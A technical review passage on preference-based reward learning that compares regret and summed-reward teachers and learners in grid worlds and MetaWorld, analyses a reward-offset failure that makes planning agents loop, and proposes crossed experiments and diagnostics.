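Tuning can also favour the matched combinations. The researchers reused the settings from their matched test unless they said otherwise. But in a test of early-ending segments, they chose a learning rate for each condition from five candidates, using 30 of the 100 worlds, and replaced those worlds with new ones before the final run. A crossed experiment should tune each of its four combinations this way. Otherwise a mismatched learner may do badly because its learning rate suits other labels.

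### One table of scores, two agents

The follow-up paper by Knox and colleagues covers only regret labels, but it avoids most of these complications. The researchers fitted a table of scores $\hat g(s,a)$ to the labels and gave it to two agents. A planning agent treats the scores as rewards and looks for the policy with the highest total, as a partial-return learner would. A greedy agent takes the highest-scoring action in each state, which is correct if the scores are advantages. Both agents have the same scores, so any difference in their returns comes from how each agent uses them.

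With exact advantages, the greedy agent and the planning agent would both behave optimally, but the fitted scores have errors and may include a constant that the labels don't determine. The constant doesn't affect the greedy agent's choices, because adding the same number to every score leaves the best action unchanged, but it may affect the planning agent's. The table shows the effect of different constants in the corridor.

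| Added constant $c$ | Walk from state 1 to the goal | One bump into the wall | One round trip between states 2 and 3 | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | Reaches the goal |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1 | Reaches the goal |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | Never finishes |

A bump is worth $c-1$ and a round trip $2c-2$, so both are positive only when $c$ is above 1, the threshold given earlier. The agent can then keep gaining points by repeating either one, but it can collect the points for reaching the goal only once.

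A constant that is too low pushes the agent to end the task as soon as possible. This is harmless in the corridor, where the task ends only at the goal. But suppose a step left from state 1 led into a pit instead of the wall, ending the task with a reward of −10. That step has an advantage of −7, so after the shift, jumping into the pit gives $c-7$ and walking to the goal gives $3c$. The agent in state 1 therefore prefers the pit whenever $c$ is below −3.5.

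### Anchoring the scores at the end of the task

The repair uses the early-ending segments described above and fixes the score of every step after the end at zero. Knox and colleagues call these steps transitions from an absorbing state, a state the agent can't leave.

One comparison in the corridor shows how this works. One segment steps from state 3 into the goal and then makes a zero-reward step. The other walks from state 2 to state 3 and into the goal. Neither contains a mistake, so a regret teacher has no preference between them. With the constant added, the learner's scores are $c$ and $2c$, which are equal only if $c = 0$. If $c$ were 2, the learner would predict that the longer walk wins 88% of the time, and the labels would quickly contradict it. The same pair also helps if the teacher judges by partial return. That teacher prefers the early finish with probability 0.73, from which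 the learner can infer that an extra step lowers the return by 1.

Knox and colleagues note that researchers have also fixed the constant by normalising the learned rewards, squashing them into a fixed range or penalising large weights, but that their papers don't discuss what these choices assume about the task. Centring the rewards on zero, for instance, makes the constant depend on the behaviour in the dataset. If the corridor data contained twice as many steps left as right, spread evenly over the three states, the average advantage would be −1.11. Centring would then add 1.11 to every score, and the planning agent would never finish.

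Setting the reward after the end to zero is also an assumption. It is true by construction for a synthetic teacher, but Knox and colleagues are less sure it holds for people, who may think a robot that finishes early is free to do something else useful.

### The test in 30 worlds

Knox and colleagues tested the repair in 30 random grid worlds, with three-step segments and datasets of at least 300 labels. In one condition segments could end early, while in the other they discarded any segment that ended before its last step and drew a new one. Each fit used a single random seed and 1,000 passes through the data, down from 30,000 in the 2022 experiments.

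The paper contradicts itself about which agent benefited. According to the caption of the relevant plot, early-ending segments significantly improved the greedy agent at every dataset size except 300 ($p < 0.0007$), while the planning agent showed no significant difference except at 30,000 labels ($p = 0.04$). The main text, however, reports a large effect on the planning agent and no noticeable effect on the greedy one. The version Knox and colleagues published at AAAI in 2024 has the same caption and conflict.

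The caption almost certainly swaps the two names. An added constant can't change which action scores highest, so the greedy agent has no obvious reason to depend on the repair. Also, according to the introduction to the AAAI version, assuming partial return works in tasks of varying length only with this change to the data, and its summary cites the same plot as evidence that the greedy agent sometimes does much better. In an appendix to the preprint, the planning agent is the one that performs poorly without early-ending segments when the labels are stochastic, although the caption there has the same reversal. With the names exchanged, the planning agent improved significantly at every size above 300 for both kinds of labels.

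The learned scores support this reading. Including early-ending segments moved the highest scores significantly closer to their correct value of zero at every dataset size, and larger datasets moved them closer still, but they never reached zero everywhere. Knox and colleagues conclude that the planning agent still does worse than the greedy one after the repair, but not catastrophically.

### Loops and the remaining errors

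The errors that remain can differ from state to state, so a single constant no longer describes them. Knox and colleagues looked for a simpler way to predict their effect and settled on loops, meaning segments that start and end in the same state. If some loop has a positive total score, the planning agent can repeat it forever and has no reason to finish. If every loop has a negative total, going on forever is infinitely bad, so the planning agent finishes the task if it can. Whether either tendency helps depends on what the true reward calls for:

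| Best behaviour under the true reward | Some loop gains points | Every loop loses points |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the task | Greedy agent should do at least as well | Planning agent should do at least as well |
| Go on forever | Planning agent should do at least as well | Greedy agent should do at least as well |

The corridor with $c = 2$ belongs in the top left cell, since the greedy agent walks to the goal while the planning agent loops. For the top right cell, suppose that limited data produced scores of −0.3 for stepping right from state 2 and −0.1 for stepping left, while all other scores were exact. The greedy agent would step left from state 2, step right from state 1 and repeat this forever. The planning agent would step right from state 2, because losing 0.3 once is better than losing 0.1 on every round trip.

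Both the preprint and the AAAI version print this rule with the winners swapped in all four cells, which contradicts the explanation beneath it. In a task where the best policy finishes, the printed rule would favour an agent that never does. The researchers surely intended the version in the explanation.

Knox and colleagues tested the rule in 90 very small worlds, 3 or 5 cells high and 1 or 2 wide. In 60 of them the best policy ends the task. In the other 30 every ordinary step earns a point, so the best policy goes on forever. They ran each world with every combination of label count (10, 100 or 1,000), segment length (one or two steps) and label type (noiseless or stochastic), for a total of 1,080 runs. The two agents had different returns in only 75 runs (7%). They report that the difference went in the predicted direction in 73 of those. In the other two, both agents were near-optimal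 and their returns were less than 0.1 apart.

This is a strong result, with some qualifications. The rule came from a detailed analysis of 90 small worlds, apparently the same 90 it was tested on, so the test wasn't independent. The rule doesn't predict whether there will be a difference, and 93% of runs had none. It also doesn't hold in every possible world. In the corridor with a pit and a constant of −4, every loop loses points and the task should end, but the planning agent in state 1 ends it in the wrong place while the greedy agent walks to the goal. Knox and colleagues don't know what determines the sign of the best loop in a learned table, so an engineer can check the sign after training but can't yet predict it.

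When the researchers set the highest score in every state to zero, no loop could gain points, and the differences between the agents disappeared. This confirms that the non-zero maxima caused the differences.

In the Q-learning experiment described earlier, agents learned faster from the advantages than from the true rewards. Knox and colleagues add that the greedy agent did better than every version that ran Q-learning, because it could already act on the scores in the first episode.

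### The same failure with human labels

The human dataset in which Knox and colleagues first met this problem covers one delivery task on a 10-by-10 grid. After they excluded participants who misunderstood the task, it contained 1,812 labels from 50 people, collected in two rounds. None of the segments in the 1,437 first-round labels ended early. A partial-return learner trained on these labels produced a policy with a normalised return of −12.7, far below a random policy's 0. A regret learner trained on the same labels scored 0.999.

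A score of −12.7 most likely means the van never finished. An agent that ends the task in failure loses only 50 points, while one that loses a point per step forever has a return of about −1,000 at the discount factor of 0.999 that the researchers used for scoring.

For the second round, the researchers added pairs that compared a segment that ended the task with either a segment that did not or a copy of itself without the first one or two steps and with the same number of zero-reward steps at the end. To find out which pairs mattered, they removed only those with early-ending segments from the full dataset. The scores went back to −12.7 and 0.999.

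The other new pairs had not helped because both segments in each pair still contained three ordinary steps, counting the step that ended the task. Any constant added to the scores therefore cancelled, as it had in the first round.

With the full dataset, the partial-return learner was near-optimal too. Knox and colleagues also split the labels at random into equal parts and trained both learners on each part. With 10 parts or fewer, each with at least about 180 labels, both learners were near-optimal every time, although the regret learner's average return was higher. With 20 to 100 parts, the regret learner was near-optimal more often. The difference in returns was significant at the 5% level for 5, 10, 20 and 50 parts, but not for 100, where each part had about 18 labels.

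Most of the gap between −12.7 and 0.999 therefore came from the missing constant. An experimenter who had stopped after the first round could easily have wrongly concluded that a partial-return learner fails that badly just because people judge by something closer to regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues guarded against this mistake in their later study by adding the 50 synthetic comparisons mentioned earlier. The result comes from a single task, so the size of the failure may differ on other tasks.

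### Diagnostics

A few checks help to find out why a combination of teacher and learner has failed:

- Compare the learner's average loss with the entropy of the teacher's labels, which the experimenter can calculate because the teacher's probabilities are known. If a gap remains however many labels the learner gets, its preference model or its reward function can't express what the teacher judges by. If there is no gap and the policy is still bad, the labels have probably left something undetermined, such as the constant.
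- Run a greedy agent and a planning agent on the same scores. If only the greedy agent succeeds, suspect the constant. If only the planning agent succeeds, the scores behave more like rewards than advantages, perhaps because the reward function has too few weights.
- Plot the highest learned score in each state. With regret labels and a full table, these should approach zero as the dataset grows.
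- Look for loops that gain points. In a deterministic world, reverse the sign of every score and run the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths that also detects loops with a negative total.
- Report how many policies never finish, next to the average score. Raising low scores to −1 makes an agent that wanders forever look much like one that is merely worse than random.
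- Repeat the fit without early-ending segments. If the partial-return learner collapses and the regret learner doesn't, the original comparison depended on those segments, and the report of the experiment should give their share of the data.
- Repeat the mismatched combinations with a full table of rewards and newly tuned settings before blaming the preference model.

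## Running the test in larger tasks, where labels must be estimated

An experimenter can solve a grid world exactly, but not a simulated robot arm's task, because the arm's positions and movements are continuous. Summed reward is still easy to compute because the simulator provides a reward at every step. Regret requires $V^*$ and $Q^*$, which the experimenter has to estimate with trained neural networks. A regret teacher's regret values can therefore be inaccurate even if the experimenter adds no noise to the labels.

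Most of the evidence comes from MetaWorld, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks such as opening a door or pressing a button. The regret teachers there came from soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a critic to estimate action values and an actor to give the probability of each action. Labels can come from either the critic's values or the actor's probabilities.

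### Labels from a critic

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, used the critic. For each of six MetaWorld tasks, they followed these steps:

1. Train a mediocre policy, aiming for about 50% success, and record 2,500 episodes with random noise added to its actions. The recorded success rates ranged from 16% to 60%.
2. Cut segments of 64 steps from the recordings at random.
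3. Train an SAC oracle to 100% success, with the recorded episodes included in its training data so that the critic would be accurate on them.
4. Estimate each segment's regret with the oracle and label the pairs.

The sparse datasets had 20,000 segments, each used in a single comparison. The dense datasets had 2,500 segments, and every pair was compared, for a total of about 3.1 million comparisons.

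Hejna and colleagues could carry out the fourth step in several ways, which are equivalent in theory but gave different estimates in practice. They could subtract $V^*$ from $Q^*$ at every step, use the actor's log probabilities, run the oracle's policy from the states in the segment and average the returns, or use the short formula for deterministic tasks. They chose the short formula because it reduced variance and usually agreed best with the others. It uses the critic only at the segment's first and last states, while the step-by-step version adds up 64 separate errors.

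The estimates could agree and still be wrong, because they all depend on the same trained oracle and may share its errors. The chosen estimate is also slightly inconsistent. SAC's values include a bonus for acting unpredictably, but the researchers estimated $V^*$ by averaging the critic's action values over 64 sampled actions, which leaves out the bonus for the current step. This omission matters little if the bonus is similar at both ends of a segment.

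Hejna and colleagues also had to make the goal's position visible to the robot, which MetaWorld normally hides, because they found this necessary for good regret labels. A summed-reward teacher could have labelled the tasks without this change.

### Labels from an expert's log probabilities

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, used the actor instead. Their teacher adds up the log probabilities that an expert SAC policy gives to the actions in a segment, and the segment with the higher total is better. The justification comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises its reward plus a temperature $\alpha$ times the entropy of its policy. With a finite set of actions, the optimal values and policy satisfy

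$$V^*(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q^*(s,a')/\alpha}}$$

The denominator on the right equals $e^{V^*(s)/\alpha}$. The policy is therefore $e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\alpha}$, and taking logarithms gives

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

With continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum and $\pi^*$ is a probability density. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, $V^*$ approaches the largest $Q^*$ and the definitions reduce to the ordinary ones.

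At any positive temperature, this advantage differs from the ordinary one. Suppose every state in one segment offers two equally good actions, while every state in another has one action far better than the rest. If the agent always acts optimally, both segments have an ordinary regret of zero. But the expert gives each good action in the first segment a probability of one half, so the log-probability is −0.69 per step and −44 over 64 steps, compared with a total of about zero for the second segment. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the advantages differ by 4.4, and a logistic teacher would prefer the second segment 99% of the time.

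Continuous actions cause a similar effect. If the expert's actions are normally distributed, an action at the mean has a log density of 1.38 when the standard deviation is 0.1 and −0.23 when it is 0.5. A log-probability teacher therefore favours segments that require precision, even when no segment contains a mistake.

The identity also holds only for the optimal policy, which a trained actor approximates. On Taranovic and colleagues' ten MetaWorld tasks, the best policies succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. Their segments came from four checkpoints of varying quality, so many contain states that a good policy rarely visits, and its log probabilities may be unreliable there. Hejna and colleagues had considered the same estimate and preferred the short formula. Taranovic and colleagues call log probabilities a principled and efficient surrogate for expert labels, but they don't report checking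 them against another estimate.

### The same identity in the learner

Contrastive preference learning (CPL), proposed by Hejna and colleagues, uses the identity in the other direction. It replaces each advantage in the regret model with $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$ and fits the policy $\pi$ directly to the labels. Because the action probabilities in each state must sum to one, the learner can't add a constant to every score. This removes the problem that made planning agents loop forever in the grid worlds, and CPL needs no planning anyway.

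The MetaWorld version makes two compromises. First, its policy is a Gaussian of fixed width, so the log probability of an action is, up to constants, the negative squared distance between that action and the policy's mean action. An error of a given size therefore lowers the log probability by the same amount in every state, although it may matter much more near a door handle than in mid-air. As a result, the learner can't represent most advantage functions exactly.

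The other compromise is that Hejna and colleagues multiply the losing segment's score by 0.5. Many policies fit a limited set of labels equally well, and the change is meant to discourage those that favour actions missing from the dataset. If both segments score −4, the unmodified model gives the winner a probability of 0.50, while the modified one gives it 0.12. So even with exact regret labels, the teacher in CPL's test would match CPL's model only approximately.

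### Which teacher labelled for which learners

In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) extended the MetaWorld experiments with a new regret-based method, PPL, and their own SAC critic. They did not retrain the critic on the recorded episodes, and they warn that their labels may be noisier than those of Hejna and colleagues. All their learners used the same labels.

The usual return-based baseline, P-IQL, fits a reward function under the summed-reward model and then runs implicit Q-learning, which learns a policy from recordings alone. Inverse preference learning (IPL; Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) also assumes summed reward but fits action values and derives the rewards from them. Hindsight preference learning (Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives each step a reward that also depends on what happens later. The IPL and hindsight preference learning papers both used MetaWorld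 segments labelled by summed reward.

| Work | What the teacher judged by | Reward-based learners | Other preference learners | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hejna and colleagues | Regret, from an SAC critic | P-IQL, PPO | CPL | Six MetaWorld |
| Cho and colleagues | Regret, from an SAC critic | P-IQL | CPL, PPL | Six MetaWorld |
| Taranovic and colleagues | Log probabilities of an SAC policy | P-IQL, Preference Transformer, IPL | CPL, PAWS | Ten MetaWorld, four locomotion |
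| Assmus and colleagues | Bootstrapped return for SP3O, total reward for the others | None | SP3O, P3O, Online DPO, ZPG | Three locomotion |
| Inverse preference learning | Summed reward | IPL, P-IQL | | MetaWorld |
| Hindsight preference learning | Summed reward | Hindsight preference learning | | MetaWorld |

PPO in the first row is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Hejna and colleagues ran it on a learned reward function for 3.84 million additional practice steps. Preference Transformer fits rewards that can depend on earlier steps.

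In the robot experiments of Assmus and colleagues, each learner was paired only with a teacher suited to it. For SP3O, the teacher added a segment's reward to the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect in the same run. This is bootstrapped return with $V$ estimated from one sample. For the three competing methods, the teacher compared complete runs by total reward. The teachers also differed in other ways.

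Assmus and colleagues gave every method except ZPG the same number of time steps to compare. For 1,000-step runs, this meant 45 pairs of complete runs for Online DPO and P3O, and 2,250 pairs of 20-step segments for SP3O. The teacher judged each pair 50 times. The researchers argue that equal time steps keep SP3O from giving its teacher more information, but SP3O's labels also depended on rewards after each segment ended. SP3O's lead on long tasks could therefore come from having more labels, from the statistic used to produce them or from the algorithm.

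### How the return-based learners performed

Hejna and colleagues found that CPL generally beat P-IQL. When the learners were given exact positions instead of images, CPL outperformed earlier methods on five of the six tasks with sparse comparisons, and it did even better with dense ones. When they were given images, CPL and P-IQL were about even with sparse comparisons, but CPL won on four tasks and tied on a fifth with dense ones.

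Cho and colleagues' later experiments reversed this order, with P-IQL achieving a higher success rate than CPL in 23 of 24 combinations of task and dataset. PPL had a higher success rate than P-IQL in only 14 of the 24. The table gives success rates averaged across tasks. The PAWS figures are for its Transformer version.

| Dataset | P-IQL | CPL | Paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho: one recording policy, dense | 62.7% | 50.9% | 68.2% |
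| Cho: one recording policy, sparse | 68.7% | 51.1% | 71.7% |
| Cho: two recording policies, dense | 52.3% | 34.1% | 57.5% |
| Cho: two recording policies, sparse | 57.8% | 40.4% | 66.2% |
| Taranovic: 50 preferences | 48.9% | 42.9% | 51.6% |
| Taranovic: 500 preferences | 70.7% | 67.6% | 78.2% |

CPL did much worse in Cho and colleagues' experiments than in the original ones, and the reason is unclear. They had obtained the original recordings and used the same six tasks, so noisier labels are a plausible cause. On all four datasets, CPL even averaged lower than supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the recordings and then only the preferred segments. With one recording policy and dense comparisons, for example, CPL averaged 50.9% and supervised fine-tuning averaged 58.4%.

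With Taranovic and colleagues' labels, the ranking is surprising for a different reason. The teacher added up an expert's log probabilities, which is almost exactly what CPL assumes, yet CPL did worse than P-IQL at both dataset sizes. With 50 preferences it also did worse than simple imitation of the recordings (46.2% success), so having the right preference model isn't enough to ensure good performance.

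### What the rankings mix together

If a paper's teacher judges by the statistic that its own method assumes, the method has a matched test and a return-based baseline has a mismatched one. The size of the gap then depends on both the quality of the algorithms and how well each one's preference model fits the labels. In the notation of the crossed experiment, let N be the new method and B the baseline. A paper with only regret labels reports

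$$S(R,N) - S(R,B)$$

To interpret this, a reader also needs $S(P,N) - S(P,B)$, the gap on summed-reward labels. If N leads by a similar amount on both kinds of labels, it is probably the better algorithm. If it leads on regret labels but trails on summed-reward labels, its advantage depends on the teacher.

None of the four recent papers reports both comparisons on the larger tasks. The inverse and hindsight preference learning studies don't either, because their scripted MetaWorld labels came only from summed reward. Knox and colleagues (2022) tested both learners with both teachers, but only in grid worlds.

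The mismatch may not hurt the baseline. Hejna and colleagues argue that regret labels should help P-IQL, because the optimal advantage is a heavily shaped reward. They also extend Knox and colleagues' proof about optimal policies to maximum-entropy learning. But in the 100 grid worlds, a return-based learner did worse on regret labels than on summed-reward labels. Theory and small experiments therefore don't show whether a published comparison favours CPL or P-IQL.

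Other design choices can have effects of similar size. Taranovic and colleagues believe that other methods fail because they learn from whole segments but score single steps. Many different sets of step scores add up to the same total, so the individual scores can be badly wrong even when the learner ranks segments well. PAWS avoids this by updating the policy with the same weight for every action in a segment, based on the segment's total.

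One experiment tested the idea by keeping the preference model fixed and changing only the update. With 500 preferences, PAWS succeeded 78% of the time with either of two network types. Updating from single-step scores instead gave 67% with one and 63% with the other. These gaps of 11 and 15 points are larger than PAWS's 7.5-point lead over P-IQL, and a difference in preference models can't explain them.

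The recordings also favoured PAWS somewhat. Each segment came from a single policy checkpoint, so its actions were probably of similar quality, and giving them equal weight did little harm. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that single-step weights would probably have done better if they had added independent noise to each action, as Hejna and colleagues did.

Tuning also affects the results. Hejna and colleagues tuned every method on 10,000 comparisons and kept the same settings when they added more. P-IQL sometimes got worse with the extra data. On the door-opening task, its reward model fitted the labels almost perfectly with two comparisons per segment, but had a loss of about 0.16 with 16. The researchers attribute this to underfitting, which a larger network or longer training might have fixed.

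Results on human labels are ambiguous in the same way. Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on existing human comparisons of simulated walking and hopping robots. CPL scored higher than P-IQL on one hopping dataset (109.1 to 88.6) but lower on one walking dataset (48.3 to 71.6). They suggest that the walking labels may not follow regret, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance. This explanation is reasonable, but by the same reasoning, CPL may have succeeded on labels from a regret teacher because those labels do follow regret.

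Taranovic and colleagues collected 50 labels from each of ten people on two MetaWorld tasks. With these labels, IPL succeeded 76.2% of the time on the door-opening task and P-IQL 64.0%. With 50 labels from the synthetic teacher, IPL succeeded 47% of the time and P-IQL 52%. The change in teacher may have reversed the order, but imitation's success rate also rose from 48% to 73.6%, so something besides the labels probably changed.

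A crossed test would require little beyond additional training. The numbers used in Hejna and colleagues' short formula are also enough to compute summed reward and bootstrapped return. An experimenter could therefore label the same set of segment pairs with three teachers, without recording new behaviour.

The three sets of labels may not be equally informative. Cho and colleagues show that in a MetaWorld task where the robot picks an object out of a bin, most of the reward comes when the robot finishes, so a summed-reward teacher would have little basis for choosing between two early segments. Regret is spread more evenly over the episode. The experimenter should report how often each teacher is nearly indifferent, because a learner may do badly only because its labels carry little information.

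The choice of tasks can hide another difference. Taranovic and colleagues ran their locomotion tasks for exactly 250 steps, and Assmus and colleagues left out environments where runs often end early. Because their runs have a fixed length, these experiments can't reproduce the failure that made a return-based learner collapse on the delivery task.

### Likelihood mismatch

Cho and colleagues think that CPL has a more basic problem. They define regret as the difference between the return an optimal agent could have expected and the return the recorded agent could expect after its action:

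$$\text{regret}^{\pi}(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $\pi$ is the behaviour policy, which produced the segment. The usual definition uses $Q^*$ instead of $Q^\pi$, the same difference as with RePO. Cho and colleagues say that a learner using the usual definition treats every segment as if an optimal policy had produced it. When segments from good and bad agents lead to conflicting labels, the learner attributes the conflict to randomness in the environment. They call this likelihood mismatch.

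In the corridor, a correct step can have a higher regret than a mistake if action values are computed under the agent's own policy. One agent moves at random and happens to step right from state 2, which is correct. State 3 is worth −6 under its policy, so the step's action value is −7. The optimal value of state 2 is −2, so the regret is 5. A second agent steps left from state 2 by mistake but walks optimally afterwards, so its step has an action value of −4 and a regret of 2.

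A teacher that uses this definition therefore prefers the mistaken step 95% of the time. If the learner has no information about which agent took which step, it may infer that left is better. A teacher that judges by the usual regret would prefer the step right 88% of the time, whichever agent took it, so this conflict would not arise.

PPL corrects for the behaviour policy by adding a second term to CPL's score. Cho and colleagues prove that, in maximum-entropy learning,

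$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \alpha\,\bar D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*; s,a)$$

where $\bar D_{\text{KL}}$ is the expected discounted sum of the KL divergences between the behaviour policy and the optimal policy over all later states. An action's score is then its optimal advantage minus a penalty for how poorly the agent is likely to behave afterwards. If the agent is optimal, the penalty is zero and PPL reduces to CPL.

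Whether this is a correction depends on the teacher. Cho and colleagues say that a single pretrained SAC oracle served as the critic for their labels. Such a critic estimates what would happen if the oracle took over, regardless of which policy recorded the segment. If the labels came from that critic alone, they followed the usual definition of regret. In that case CPL, not PPL, was the learner that matched the teacher, even though PPL did better in the experiment.

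The details of PPL suggest another explanation for its success. Estimating the penalty exactly would require new runs from every recorded step. To save computation, PPL uses the next $L$ steps of the same segment instead and averages over them. When the terms that depend on the learned policy are collected, the action at step $u$, counting from zero, has a weight of

$$1 + \frac{\min(u,L)}{L}$$

The first action counts once, and every action from step $L$ onwards counts twice. The remaining terms contain only the behaviour policies' probabilities.

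This helps to interpret an experiment in which Cho and colleagues replaced the real behaviour policies with the assumption that each agent had been certain to take its recorded actions. The remaining terms should then cancel between segments of equal length, leaving CPL with extra weight on later actions. On recordings from one policy, this simplified version did only slightly worse than full PPL, so much of PPL's lead there may come from the extra weight rather than from information about the behaviour policy. On recordings from two policies, it did substantially worse, so that information seems to have helped there.

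A direct test would use two teachers, one judging by the usual regret and the other by the version based on behaviour policies. If likelihood mismatch is the main cause of CPL's poor results, CPL's performance should drop much more than PPL's when the second teacher replaces the first.

### Teachers that weight steps by position

Partial return and regret both count every step in a segment equally, apart from any discounting. A person who watches a clip may remember the end better than the beginning. B-Pref, a benchmark that Lee and colleagues published in 2021, includes a "myopic" teacher based on this idea. It compares segments of $H$ steps by

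$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t$$

This differs from ordinary discounting because the last step has full weight and earlier steps have less. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and segments of 64 steps, the last ten steps have about 65% of the total weight, and the first step has about a thousandth of the last step's weight. Suppose two segments each contain a single reward of 1, at the first step in one segment and at the last step in the other. An equal-weight teacher has no preference, while a myopic logistic teacher prefers the segment with the late reward 73% of the time.

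B-Pref's learners still assume an equal-weight sum, so this is a mismatched test. Lee and colleagues also included teachers that make random mistakes, skip uninformative pairs or declare ties. They reported poor performance most often when the teacher gave wrong labels, either through mistakes or because of a noisy choice rule. A myopic teacher is more consistent, so it may be easier to learn from.

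The harm probably depends on how the experimenter cuts the segments. If each kind of step appears equally often at every position, the positional weights roughly average out. The learner then recovers smaller rewards in about the right proportions, and the best policy changes little. But an episode's first step can appear only at the start of a segment, and its last step only at the end, so the learner will tend to undervalue early steps and overvalue late ones. Comparing the learned rewards of similar steps at different times in an episode would reveal this bias.

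### Labels that depend on earlier steps

The value of a step can also depend on what happened before it. For example, opening a chest may be worth 1 point if the agent has already picked up a key and 0 otherwise. If the state doesn't record whether the agent has the key, both cases have the same state and action. A table with one reward for each state and action must then give both cases the same reward, and collecting more labels won't remove the resulting error.

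In 2022, Early and colleagues studied this problem using synthetic labels that gave complete trajectories numerical scores instead of choosing between pairs. The true rewards depended on hidden information, such as whether the agent had a key. They compared a model that scores each step separately with recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. The recurrent networks could recover the history-dependent rewards, and they successfully trained agents on the recovered rewards. An agent also needs the network's memory as part of its state, or it can't tell when a reward is available.

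Preference Transformer, published in 2023, applies a similar idea to pairwise comparisons. Its rewards can depend on earlier steps, and it learns how much to weight each step. It could therefore represent both a myopic teacher and one whose preferences depend on the key.

Preference Transformer was also the strongest baseline in Taranovic and colleagues' MetaWorld experiments, where its average success rate with 500 preferences was 73.5%, compared with 70.7% for P-IQL. But their teacher added up log probabilities with equal weights, so a learner needed neither memory nor special weights to fit the labels. The result suggests that Preference Transformer's extra flexibility did no harm with those labels, but it doesn't show whether it would outperform P-IQL on labels that require that flexibility. To test that, an experimenter would have to train both learners on equal-weight, recency-weighted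 and history-dependent labels for the same segment pairs.
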